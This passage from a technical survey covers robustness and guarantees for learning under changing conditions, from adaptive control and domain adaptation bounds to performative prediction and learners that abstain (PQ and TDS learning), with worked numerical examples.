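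A good controller holds the plant steady, which tends to remove the excitation, or variation in the signals, that the system needs to learn. Alexander Feldbaum studied the resulting conflict between probing and caution around 1960 under the name dual control.

### Disturbances and gains that creep upwards

Small disturbances can invalidate a stability proof, and the effect can take a long time to appear. Consider the plant dx/dt = ax + u + d with control u = −kx, where d is a disturbance and the gain k adapts by dk/dt = x². Without a disturbance, k rises until it exceeds a, the state decays to zero, and k stops rising. Now let a = 1 and d = 1. The state settles near 1/(k − 1) instead of zero, so the gain keeps rising, to about 30 after 9,000 seconds and about 60 after 72,000. The state shrinks as the gain grows, so anyone watching only the state would think the controller was improving.

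The standard remedy, called σ-modification or leakage, subtracts a small multiple of the parameter in every update. With dk/dt = x² − 0.001k, the gain levels off near 11 and the state near 0.1. The drawback is that when the disturbance goes away, the gain decays until it only just balances a, and the state settles about 0.03 from zero instead of at zero. Gibson and Acharya analyse a version of leakage that acts only while the estimate is outside a set known to contain the true parameters. They prove that it keeps all signals bounded in regression with bounded disturbances, but the error is no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

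*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) describes three other remedies. In e-modification, the leakage is proportional to the size of the error, so it stops when the error reaches zero. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small enough for the disturbance alone to explain it. Projection keeps the estimate within a chosen set, as in online gradient descent. Leakage is the same as machine learning's L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and the dead zone resembles stopping training early.

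### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed how a controller with a valid stability proof could fail on a slightly different plant. Their controller assumed a plant of the form dy/dt = −y + 2u, with the coefficients unknown. Under feedback u = −ky, this plant is stable for every positive k, so a rising gain does no harm. In the counterexample, the control passed through a fast lag before it reached the plant:

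dy/dt = −y + 2v, where v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u.

The lag responds within a fraction of a second, so an engineer could reasonably leave it out of the model. But with the lag included, the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17, and it oscillates at about 16 radians per second. A command containing a sine wave near that frequency drove the adaptive gains past the limit. A constant command combined with a small sinusoidal disturbance did too, with the gains creeping up slowly as in the example above.

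The original theorem was correct, but its assumption about the form of the plant was false, as it is to some degree for every real machine. Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the robust designs of that period into two groups. One group kept the adaptive law and required persistently exciting commands, which pull the gains back towards useful values. The other changed the law, for instance by adding leakage or a dead zone. Using projection to cap k at 10 would stop the creep in Rohrs's plant, but the designer has to know roughly how fast the neglected lag is to choose that cap. These designs therefore require a limit on the model's error instead of exact knowledge of the plant's form.

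### Robust control without learning

Robust control handles uncertainty about the plant with one fixed controller, designed to work for every plant in a specified set. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this with adaptive control, which reduces the uncertainty by estimating the plant during operation.

For the plant xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ with uₜ = −kxₜ, each step multiplies the state by a − k. If a lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the fixed gain k = 2 at least halves the state at every step. If a can be anywhere from 0 to 4, no fixed gain stabilizes the system for every a, because k would have to be within 1 of both 0 and 4. An adaptive controller can start with k = 2 and update it. If a is 4, the state doubles in the first step, the controller computes a = (x₂ − u₁)/x₁ = 4 and sets k = 4, and the next step takes the state to zero.

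Robust control is the better choice when the uncertainty is small, because it avoids that first bad step and cannot learn anything false. Adaptive control covers wider ranges of uncertainty, but it has to keep the system stable while it learns, and in practice noise would make the estimate of *a* inexact. Designers often combine the two, as in the redesigned X-15 controller, which adds an adaptive correction to a conventional baseline.

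### Parameters that keep changing

All the proofs so far assume fixed parameters. If a parameter instead rises by δ per step, and the learner corrects a fraction η of its error each time, its estimate lags behind by δ/η. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the lag is 0.1, and it doubles if δ doubles. A larger η shortens the lag but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters*, remove the lag for steady drift. Their learner also estimates the parameter's speed v̂ by comparing its present estimate with one from a time h earlier:

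τ dv̂/dt = −v̂ + (θ̂(t) − θ̂(t − h))/h.

It adds v̂ to the usual gradient update. Under persistent excitation, and with a suitable filter constant τ, the remaining error is at most a constant times the parameter's largest acceleration (its second derivative). The usual methods, by contrast, have to keep responding to the parameter's speed. If the parameter changes at a constant rate, the error falls to zero exponentially fast.

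How much this helps depends on how the parameter changes. A parameter that follows sin(ωt) has a maximum speed of ω and a maximum acceleration of ω², so its maximum acceleration is a tenth of its maximum speed when ω = 0.1 but ten times its maximum speed when ω = 10. The theorem excludes sudden jumps. It also assumes bounded inputs and no disturbances. Because it covers only estimation, it does not show that a controller using these estimates would be stable.

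Changing a controller's gains can itself cause instability, even if every setting would be stable when left alone. Suppose a plant and its controller together multiply a two-part state by one of two matrices:

A₁ = [0 2; 0 0] and A₂ = [0 0; 2 0].

Alternating between two matrices can quadruple a system's state every two steps, even if applying either matrix twice in a row takes every state to zero. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) rules this out with a condition due to Gerhard Kreisselmeier in 1986. Each matrix must be stable with the same constants, and the total change in the matrices over any n steps must be at most a constant times √n. The alternating example violates this condition because its total change is 2n, which grows faster than √n. The condition also allows for a small persistent modelling error.

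Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, prove stability for a complete control loop whose parameters keep changing. The plant is

xₖ₊₁ = A(θₖ)xₖ + B(θₖ)uₖ + wₖ,

where A and B are known functions of the unknown parameters θₖ, and wₖ is a bounded disturbance. At every step, the controller updates its estimate by gradient descent with projection. It then applies the linear quadratic regulator for that estimate, which is the feedback rule that would minimise a quadratic cost if the estimate were exact and permanent. Engineers call this pretence certainty equivalence.

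The proof adds a Lyapunov function for the state to the squared parameter error. When the true parameters move, the squared error can rise by at most 2d‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖, where d is the diameter of the set known to contain them. The proof for moving comparators in online learning dealt with movement in the same way. The result is

Σ‖xₖ‖² ≤ c₁‖x₀‖² + c₂‖θ̂₀ − θ₀‖² + c₃Σ‖wₖ‖² + c₄Σ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

The last sum is the path length of the parameters. If the total disturbance and the path length are both finite, the state tends to zero. If the parameters drift at a steady rate, the state stays bounded, and the drift raises its average square by at most an amount proportional to the drift rate. Quadrupling the drift rate therefore doubles the drift's contribution to the bound on the state's typical size.

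The theorem does not require persistent excitation, so the loop can be stable while the estimates are wrong. It requires the set of possible parameters to be "small enough", and Bartos and colleagues admit that the exact limit is hard to work out in practice. They tested the method on a simulated drone with changing wind and an unknown moment of inertia. The fixed initial controller lost control of the drone. The adaptive version brought the drone to rest when the wind died down and kept it from diverging when the wind repeatedly switched direction. In a simpler linear simulation, adding random noise to the control input also let the learner find the true inertia and track the wind, but Bartos and colleagues have not yet proved that this always works.

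## The statistical view: limit how far the data can move

Many learners get no feedback after a shift, unlike an online learner, which receives its losses as feedback, or a controller, which receives measurements of its plant. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model may wait years to find out which diagnoses were right. Statisticians therefore bound the error after the shift (the target error) using the error before it (the source error) and a limit on how far apart the two distributions are.

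The simplest guarantee has a one-line proof. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A wrong prediction is an event, so

target error ≤ source error + total variation distance.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3% of office mail, and the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between office and personal mail. The filter then misclassifies at most 5% of personal mail. The same 2-point limit on the increase in error holds for every classifier and every cause of the shift, including a change in what counts as spam. The user needs only a good reason to believe the limit, not a causal model, an experiment or labeled personal mail. But real shifts are often so large that the bound is useless, and tighter bounds need further assumptions.

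### Importance weighting

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are type 1 and 10% are type 2, and at a second hospital the shares are reversed. A model errs on 2% of type 1 patients and 30% of type 2 patients, so its error rises from 4.8% at the first hospital to 27.2% at the second. The total variation distance between the two patient populations is 0.8, so the simple bound guarantees only that the error at the second hospital is at most 84.8%.

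Under covariate shift, the first hospital's records are enough to estimate the 27.2%. Let p and q be the source and target distributions of the inputs, and let L(x) be the expected loss at input x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

Σ q(x)L(x) = Σ p(x)w(x)L(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The weights are 1/9 for type 1 and 9 for type 2, and the weighted error is 0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.2%. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to calculate the weights. The learner can also train on the weighted loss, so that a mistake on a type 2 patient counts 81 times as much as one on a type 1 patient.

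The weighted estimate is less precise, because about 100 type 2 patients in every 1,000 carry 90% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by the average squared weight, which is 8.1 here, so 1,000 source samples are worth about 123 target samples. If only 1% of the source patients were type 2, the same 1,000 samples would be worth about 12, and if none were, no weighting could help. The problem also grows with the number of features. When three independent features all shift this much, the average squared weight is 8.1³, or about 530, and 1,000 samples are worth fewer than two.

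### The domain adaptation bound

Many changes in the inputs do not matter to the classifiers that a learner is considering. If a new camera makes every image brighter, the total variation distance may be close to 1, but classifiers that ignore brightness are unaffected. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound that takes this into account. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner chooses from. Let D be the largest change, between source and target, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. Let λ be the lowest total of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve. Then every h in H satisfies

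err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + λ.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier for which err_S(h*) + err_T(h*) = λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. Whenever they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + λ.

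The learner can estimate err_S(h) from labelled source data, and D from unlabelled inputs, since checking whether two classifiers disagree takes no labels. But estimating λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error on the target. Suppose newsletters make up 20% of both office and personal mail, and people want them at work but treat them as junk at home. The inputs have not changed, so D is zero, and a filter can be perfect on office mail. But any filter that treats all newsletters alike misclassifies them in one of the two mailboxes, so λ is at least 20%.

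More source data does not help with this. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound in which the number of source samples n appears only in a sampling error of order 1/√n. The distance between the inputs and the difference between the labelling rules stay the same as n grows.

The bound suggests a method that many engineers use with neural networks: learn features for which source and target look alike, which makes D small, and keep the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which this method fails, and a smaller example shows why. Suppose the source inputs are 1 and 2 with labels 0 and 1, and the target inputs are 3 and 4 with labels 1 and 0. A network that merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 matches the two distributions perfectly and can have zero source error, but it then gets every target label wrong. Merging the inputs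 reduces D to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected without target labels.

### When adaptation is impossible

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that λ is still necessary under covariate shift, even when the source and target inputs are nearly identical. For example, suppose the source is the even numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the target is the odd numbers. The learner chooses among thresholds, which assign label 1 to every number above some cut-off and label 0 to the rest. In one case, all numbers above 500 have label 1 and the rest have label 0. In another, the even numbers keep those labels and the odd numbers have the opposite ones.

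Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly as many even numbers as odd ones, so D is only 0.002. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because a single fixed rule labels all the numbers. The learner also sees the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs in both worlds, so, as with the clinic's first children, it cannot do well in both. Its error is at least 50% in one of them. The only term in the bound that differs is λ, which is 0 in the ordinary world and about 1 in the perverse one.

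Assuming a small λ is not enough either if D is large. A single rule might be right for both adults and children, but the clinic that had treated only adults could not identify it from its records. A learner that must answer every case therefore needs to assume that both λ and D are small, though one that may abstain has another option.

Even when enough samples would settle the question, the learner may need an enormous number of them. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, proves that this number can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Suppose there are a trillion possible inputs. A random half have label 0, the rest have label 1, and the target contains only one of the halves. The learner only has to decide which half it is, but an unlabelled target input helps only if the same input also appears in the source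 sample. With 100,000 samples from each distribution, the chance of even one match is about 1%. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels.

These are worst cases, and few people would expect the perverse world. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) criticise worst-case bounds as too pessimistic and measure average difficulty instead. They place a prior probability on each combination of source, target and labelling rule. They calculate the entropy that remains in the target labels after the learner has seen its data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a minimum error for every learner. If the ordinary world has a probability of 95%, the remaining entropy is 0.29 bits per label and the best learner's average error is 5%. At even odds,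 these figures are one bit and 50%. The learner cannot estimate the odds from the data, because the data are identical in both worlds.

Assumptions about the kind of shift can also make adaptation possible. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) extends label shift, in which diseases become more or less common but keep their symptoms. It also lets the frequency of a set of symptoms x change within each disease, by a factor h(x) that is the same for every disease. Within each disease, the probabilities of all sets of symptoms must still add up to 1. If the diseases' symptom distributions are linearly independent and every disease still occurs, this condition determines how common each disease has become. The learner never has to estimate h(x), because it cancels when the learner compares diseases for a patient with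 symptoms x. Unlabelled data alone cannot confirm that the factor is the same for every disease.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

A learner with no target data at all can prepare for a whole set of possible targets. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over every distribution Q within a distance r of the source P:

min_θ max_{Q: d(P,Q) ≤ r} E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)],

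where z is a data point and θ the model's parameters.

The choice of r can determine which model has the lower worst-case error. Suppose model A errs on 2% of type 1 patients and 30% of type 2 patients, while model B errs on 8% and 12%. Only the mix of patients can change, and the share of type 2 can rise from 10% by at most r. The worst-case error, in percent, is then 4.8 + 28r for A and 8.4 + 4r for B, so B's becomes lower once r exceeds 0.15. At r = 0.8, A's worst case is 27.2% and B's is 11.6%. But choosing B raises the error at the original hospital from 4.8% to 8.4%.

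The optimisation does not determine r, so someone has to set it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) allows two ways to do this. The designer can choose r as a requirement, as an engineer chooses the wind speed that a bridge must withstand, or estimate it from samples with a stated level of confidence. An estimate requires target data, so the designer has to rely on judgement for a shift that has not happened yet.

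Researchers often measure d with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points, then moving the data by r on average raises the expected loss by at most rL. This bound is sound, but L has to cover changes in the labels too. Gokavarapu and colleagues claim that under covariate shift it is enough to know how steeply the loss changes with the prediction and how steeply the prediction changes with the input. A model that declares every patient healthy is a counterexample. Its prediction never changes, so their claim implies that its error cannot rise. But if all type 1 patients are healthy and all type 2 patients are ill, its error rises from 10% at the first hospital to 90% at the second.

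### Retraining when the model moves the data

So far the target has been independent of the model. In performative prediction the model itself moves the data, so Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, limit how strongly the environment reacts. Let D(θ) now be the distribution that results from deploying model θ. The environment is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′,

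where W is the earth mover's distance. As before, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in θ (strong convexity), and β limits how fast its gradient changes, here with θ as well as with the data (smoothness).

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data in D(θ). To prove that retraining converges, compare two deployed models θ and θ′, whose retrained versions are a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). Write f and f′ for the expected losses under D(θ) and D(θ′). If a and b are not on the boundary of the allowed set, then ∇f(a) = 0 and ∇f′(b) = 0. Strong convexity gives

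γ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖∇f(a) − ∇f(b)‖ = ‖∇f(b)‖ = ‖∇f(b) − ∇f′(b)‖.

The last two gradients average the same function over two distributions that are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and that function changes by at most β per unit of distance. Therefore

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε < γ/β, each retraining reduces the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings cut the distance to that point at least a thousandfold. If it is 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes nearly 700 retrainings. These figures assume that the learner knows each distribution exactly. The finite-sample version of the theorem requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

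All three conditions matter. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ starts positive, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, and keeps alternating between them forever, however small ε is.

Another of their examples shows the gap between the stable model and the best one, where "best" means only that the learner's squared loss is lowest. Here x is 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx for an event, and the true probability becomes ½ + μx + εθx. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the best model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts a probability of 77% when x = 1, and the event occurs 77% of the time. The best model predicts 90%, and the event occurs 80% of the time. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its loss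 is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because they push people towards more predictable outcomes. A bank that minimised this loss could similarly gain accuracy by making risky borrowers default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and a best one are at most 2Kε/γ apart, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the environment reacts weakly (small ε), a stable model is nearly as good as a best one. Finding a best model directly is harder, because the loss after deployment can curve downwards in θ even when retraining converges.

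### Stronger reactions

Two papers from 2026 extend the convergence theorem. *Partially Performative Prediction* considers environments where only part of the shift responds to the model. If a share α does not respond, retraining converges for ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so α = 1/2 doubles the sensitivity that the theorem allows. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* combines retraining with distributionally robust optimisation. Each round minimises the worst-case loss over distributions near the latest data, instead of the loss on those data, and retraining still converges under suitable conditions.

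When the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1, retraining can diverge even though a stable model is easy to find. If the road in the earlier traffic example fills to 0.9 − 1.5f instead of 0.9 − 0.5f, the stable forecast is 0.36. Retraining from 0.4 gives 0.3, then 0.45, and the error grows by half each time. Publishing the average of the last forecast and the latest traffic instead gives 0.35, then 0.3625, and the error shrinks to a quarter of its previous size each time.

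No such trick works in general for models with many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard for ratios just above 1. That is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. For an accuracy of 0.001 on their measure, hard cases exist at a ratio of only 1.07, even with squared loss and a distribution that shifts linearly with the model. Any method that learns only by deploying models and retraining may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A designer can force the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the loss curve more strongly, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

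Their result concerns a single fixed model, and a learner that randomises can avoid it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a random mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, but a learner that picks at random between ½ and a value just below it produces equal numbers of both outcomes, and no fixed forecast does noticeably better on the resulting data. Any learner with low static regret finds such a mixture, because static regret also compares the learner with fixed models on the data its own choices produced.

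An environment can change on its own as well as in response to the learner. Zaichyk measures both kinds of movement by how easily a statistician could tell successive distributions apart, and adds them up to a total C over T rounds. The expected gap between the performance measured so far and the performance on the next distribution is of order 1/√T + C/T, and a matching lower bound rules out a better rate. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds with C = 100 give a gap of 0.01 + 0.01. If the distributions keep moving at the same average rate, more data shrinks only the 1/√T term. A learner that keeps adjusting to temporary fluctuations can itself keep C/T high. Zaichyk also proves that effects of order C/T on the next round's performance can be impossible to identify from the learner's past performance.

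## The certification view: prove the error is low or decline to answer

The bounds of the statistical view depend on a distance between source and target that users seldom know in advance and often cannot compute. Estimating D, the distance in the domain adaptation bound, takes no labels, but it requires searching over all pairs of classifiers. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) point out that every known algorithm for this takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, such as a line or a plane. In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) argue that learners that must run in a reasonable time therefore get no guarantee from these bounds without strong assumptions about the target.

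The certification view replaces the assumed limit on D with a test. The learner inspects unlabelled target inputs and abstains where it can't show that its error is low. The impossibility results for large D don't apply here, because they cover only learners that must answer every case. The learner still needs a small λ, because a single rule has to fit both source and target. The test would not detect the opposite labels in the earlier example of even and odd numbers.

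### PQ learning: declining single cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, which has never seen COVID-19. They introduced PQ learning, named after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. A fixed rule f from a known class determines all the labels. For every P, Q and f, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

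P(x ∉ S) + Q(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term is the share of source cases that the learner declines, and limiting it prevents the learner from declining everything. No such limit is possible for target cases, since all of them might be unfamiliar. If the shift is limited, however, the share of target cases declined is limited too. In the earlier example, no type of patient is more than nine times as common at the second hospital as at the first, so a learner that declines 1% of patients at the first declines at most 9% at the second.

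The second term counts errors as a share of all target cases, including those the learner declines. With ε = 1%, a learner that answers only 1% of target cases could get all of them wrong.

The learner needs the target inputs because almost any classifier has some errors, and an adversary who finds one can repeat it thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on the source labels. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs. The labels fit both rules equally well, so the learner declines every input where they differ. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule is left, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

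The proof uses the fact that the true rule f agrees with h on every source example. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted target inputs, f would meet the condition for continuing the search. The learner never declines a source example that it trained on, so it will decline few new ones from the same distribution. Suppose the class consists of rules that answer yes inside one interval and no outside it. With a million source examples, a million target inputs and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the target error to 3.1% and source refusals to 1.5%. Halving these limits takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

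The guarantee weakens quickly if no rule is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of both source and target cases, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

### TDS learning: accepting or rejecting a whole data set

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. The 2023 paper by Klivans and colleagues therefore defines an easier task, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner either rejects the target sample as a whole or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

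- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its target error is at most ε, whatever the target distribution.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but a learner can satisfy it and still reject after any shift, however small or harmless. Some algorithms accept more shifts than completeness requires. For example, one algorithm for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin accepts a broad family of single-peaked distributions, including the normal distribution.

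The most general algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁x₂. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate every moment of the target inputs up to degree 2k.
2. Reject the target if any of them is far from the corresponding source moment.
3. Otherwise, find the polynomial p of degree k that best fits the source labels, written as +1 and −1, and predict the sign of p.

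The test works because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is itself a polynomial, of degree 2k. Its average therefore depends only on moments that the learner has checked. With one feature and k = 1, two lines differ by u + vx for some numbers u and v, and the average squared difference is

u² + 2uv·E[x] + v²·E[x²].

If the source and target distributions have the same mean and mean square, two lines that are close on the source are equally close on the target, no matter how else the distributions differ.

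The true rule f is usually not a polynomial, so the proof encloses it between two polynomials of degree k, one never above f and one never below it. Let g be the root-mean-square distance between these two on the source. The lower one is within g of f, so the best fit p is too, and p is therefore within 2g of the lower polynomial. Both distances carry over to the target because they are distances between polynomials. Since f lies between the two polynomials on every input, the lower one is also within g of f on the target, so p is within 3g of f there. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p and f differ by at least 1, so the target error is at most 9g². With g = 0.05 that is 2.25%, ignoring sampling error.

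The difficulty is that the number of moments grows rapidly with their degree. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and more than 10²² up to degree 20. For halfspaces with normally distributed source inputs, the required degree grows roughly as 1/ε². Klivans and colleagues reduce this to log(1/ε) by treating two cases separately. If both labels occur in the source sample, the learner can locate the boundary precisely and check that few target inputs are close enough to it for their labels to be uncertain. If only one label occurs, low-degree moments are enough to check that target inputs seldom fall on the other side of the boundary.

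### Neural networks and imperfect rules

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. The algorithms allow any distribution of target inputs but restrict the source inputs in one of two ways. The first is to require that the inputs have bounded size and are hypercontractive, which roughly means that a few rare inputs can't account for most of the average size of any low-degree polynomial. Without hypercontractivity, the test might reject even when the distribution hasn't changed. The second is to require that large inputs are rarer than under an exponential distribution, but the algorithms are then much slower.

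Some limit on the target labels is also necessary, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove. If one target case in a million has a label of 1,000 and the learner predicts 0, that case alone adds 1 to the mean squared error, and the unlabelled inputs may not reveal this error.

If the source inputs are bounded, the running time for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which apply a smooth, S-shaped function, is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the labels and 1/ε. For a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the running time includes a factor of 2 raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε squares this factor. For general networks with k units in the first layer, the exponent also grows as k^(3/2) and doubles with each extra layer.

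If no network fits perfectly, the root-mean-square error is guaranteed to be at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error for any single network in the class. TDS learning for classification has the same kind of bound, which is weak when the distribution doesn't shift. In that case λ is twice opt, so if the best classifier has an error of 5%, the bound allows an error of up to 15% plus ε, compared with 5% plus ε in ordinary learning theory.

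Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra opt by changing what the learner minimises. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where a predictor is multiaccurate if no rule in a given class correlates noticeably with its errors. Stavropoulos defines the shift multiaccuracy error of h as

M(h) = max over f in the class of [Q(h(x) ≠ f(x)) − err_S(f)],

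which the learner can estimate without target labels. Take the rule f* whose source and target errors add up to λ. The target error of h is at most f*'s target error plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on the target. That rate is at most M(h) + err_S(f*), so

err_T(h) ≤ M(h) + λ.

In the example without a shift, a learner with M(h) ≤ ε has an error of at most 10% plus ε. An efficient procedure from earlier work turns such learners into one that reaches an error of 5% plus ε. Meeting the new definition is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect rules, so known hardness results for ordinary learning apply to it too. A user still can't calculate the final error, because λ is unknown.

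### Why the two models are equally hard

A PQ learner is easy to convert into a TDS learner, which rejects the whole target whenever the PQ learner would decline more than a small share of it. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient TDS learner that works for every source distribution can also be converted into an efficient PQ learner. This direction seems much harder because a single verdict on a data set does not show which cases are unfamiliar.

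If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer every case. If it often rejects, its decisions can help tell whether a single input came from the source or the target. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 unlabelled inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they come from the source but 98% when they come from the target. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs one at a time lowers the probability of acceptance by one percentage point in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.001 percentage points or more. With the other 999 inputs fixed at suitable values, the learner becomes a test of that one input that accepts source inputs slightly more often than target inputs.

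Boosting combines many weak tests like this into a strong one. Standard methods, such as AdaBoost, reweight the inputs at each stage. That fails here because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted data and return a classifier that is still wrong on the original target. The proof instead uses the weak tests to sort inputs into regions, and it runs the TDS learner again on the source and target inputs in each region. If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses the resulting classifier for that region. If hardly any source inputs reach a region, the PQ learner declines to answer there. If hardly any target inputs do, wrong answers there add little to the error. A new weak test splits any other region again. The conversion is efficient in theory but hardly practical, because the number of successive tests grows as the square of the TDS learner's sample size. A learner that draws 1,000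 inputs needs millions of tests.

Its main use is to transfer hardness results. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a 2021 proof by Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to "reliable" learning, in which the learner must almost entirely avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms. A fast TDS learner for halfspaces that worked for every source distribution would therefore also provide a fast way to learn intersections of halfspaces without any shift. Whether such a method exists is a long-standing open question, even for two halfspaces, so the fast TDS algorithms above probably need their assumptions about the source.

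Another way around the hardness is to let the learner query the labels of points it chooses, before it sees any target inputs. Klivans and colleagues show that halfspaces then have an efficient PQ learner for any source and target. The learner queries the labels of random points and averages the points, with a minus sign for those labelled −1. This average is nearly perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner can classify every input that is clearly on one side. It then stretches the remaining source inputs so that a reasonable share of them lie further from the boundary, and repeats until few are left. With high probability, every answer it gives on target inputs is correct.

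The drawback is the number of labels. For ten features, a 2% refusal rate and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's settings require about ten million labels per pass and up to 184 passes. The points to be labeled are also artificial, so a doctor, for example, would have to diagnose made-up patients.

### When the system has to act

In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Goel, Pei and Wang extend PQ learning to systems that act over many steps. Their learner imitates an expert, such as a human driver. It has records of situations and the expert's actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment, where actions have different effects. The learner may stop at any step, but in at most a fraction ε of runs in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping may exceed the expert's over the same steps by at most ε.

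The learner follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the training records. It compares this policy with a small set of others that also fit them, called validators, and stops as soon as any validator disagrees. This works only if some validator usually disagrees no later than the expert would, even though the learner doesn't know the expert's policy. Suppose 19 validators and a challenger, which stands in for the expert, are all drawn at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the probability that the challenger disagrees before any of the 19 validators does is at most 1/20. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some way of choosing validators at random does equally well against every possible expert.

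The number of validators does not depend on the length of the run. If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the number of recorded runs needed would grow as the square of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps would need a million times as many runs as one step. The new method avoids this increase if the expert's policy is deterministic and the total cost of a run stays bounded.

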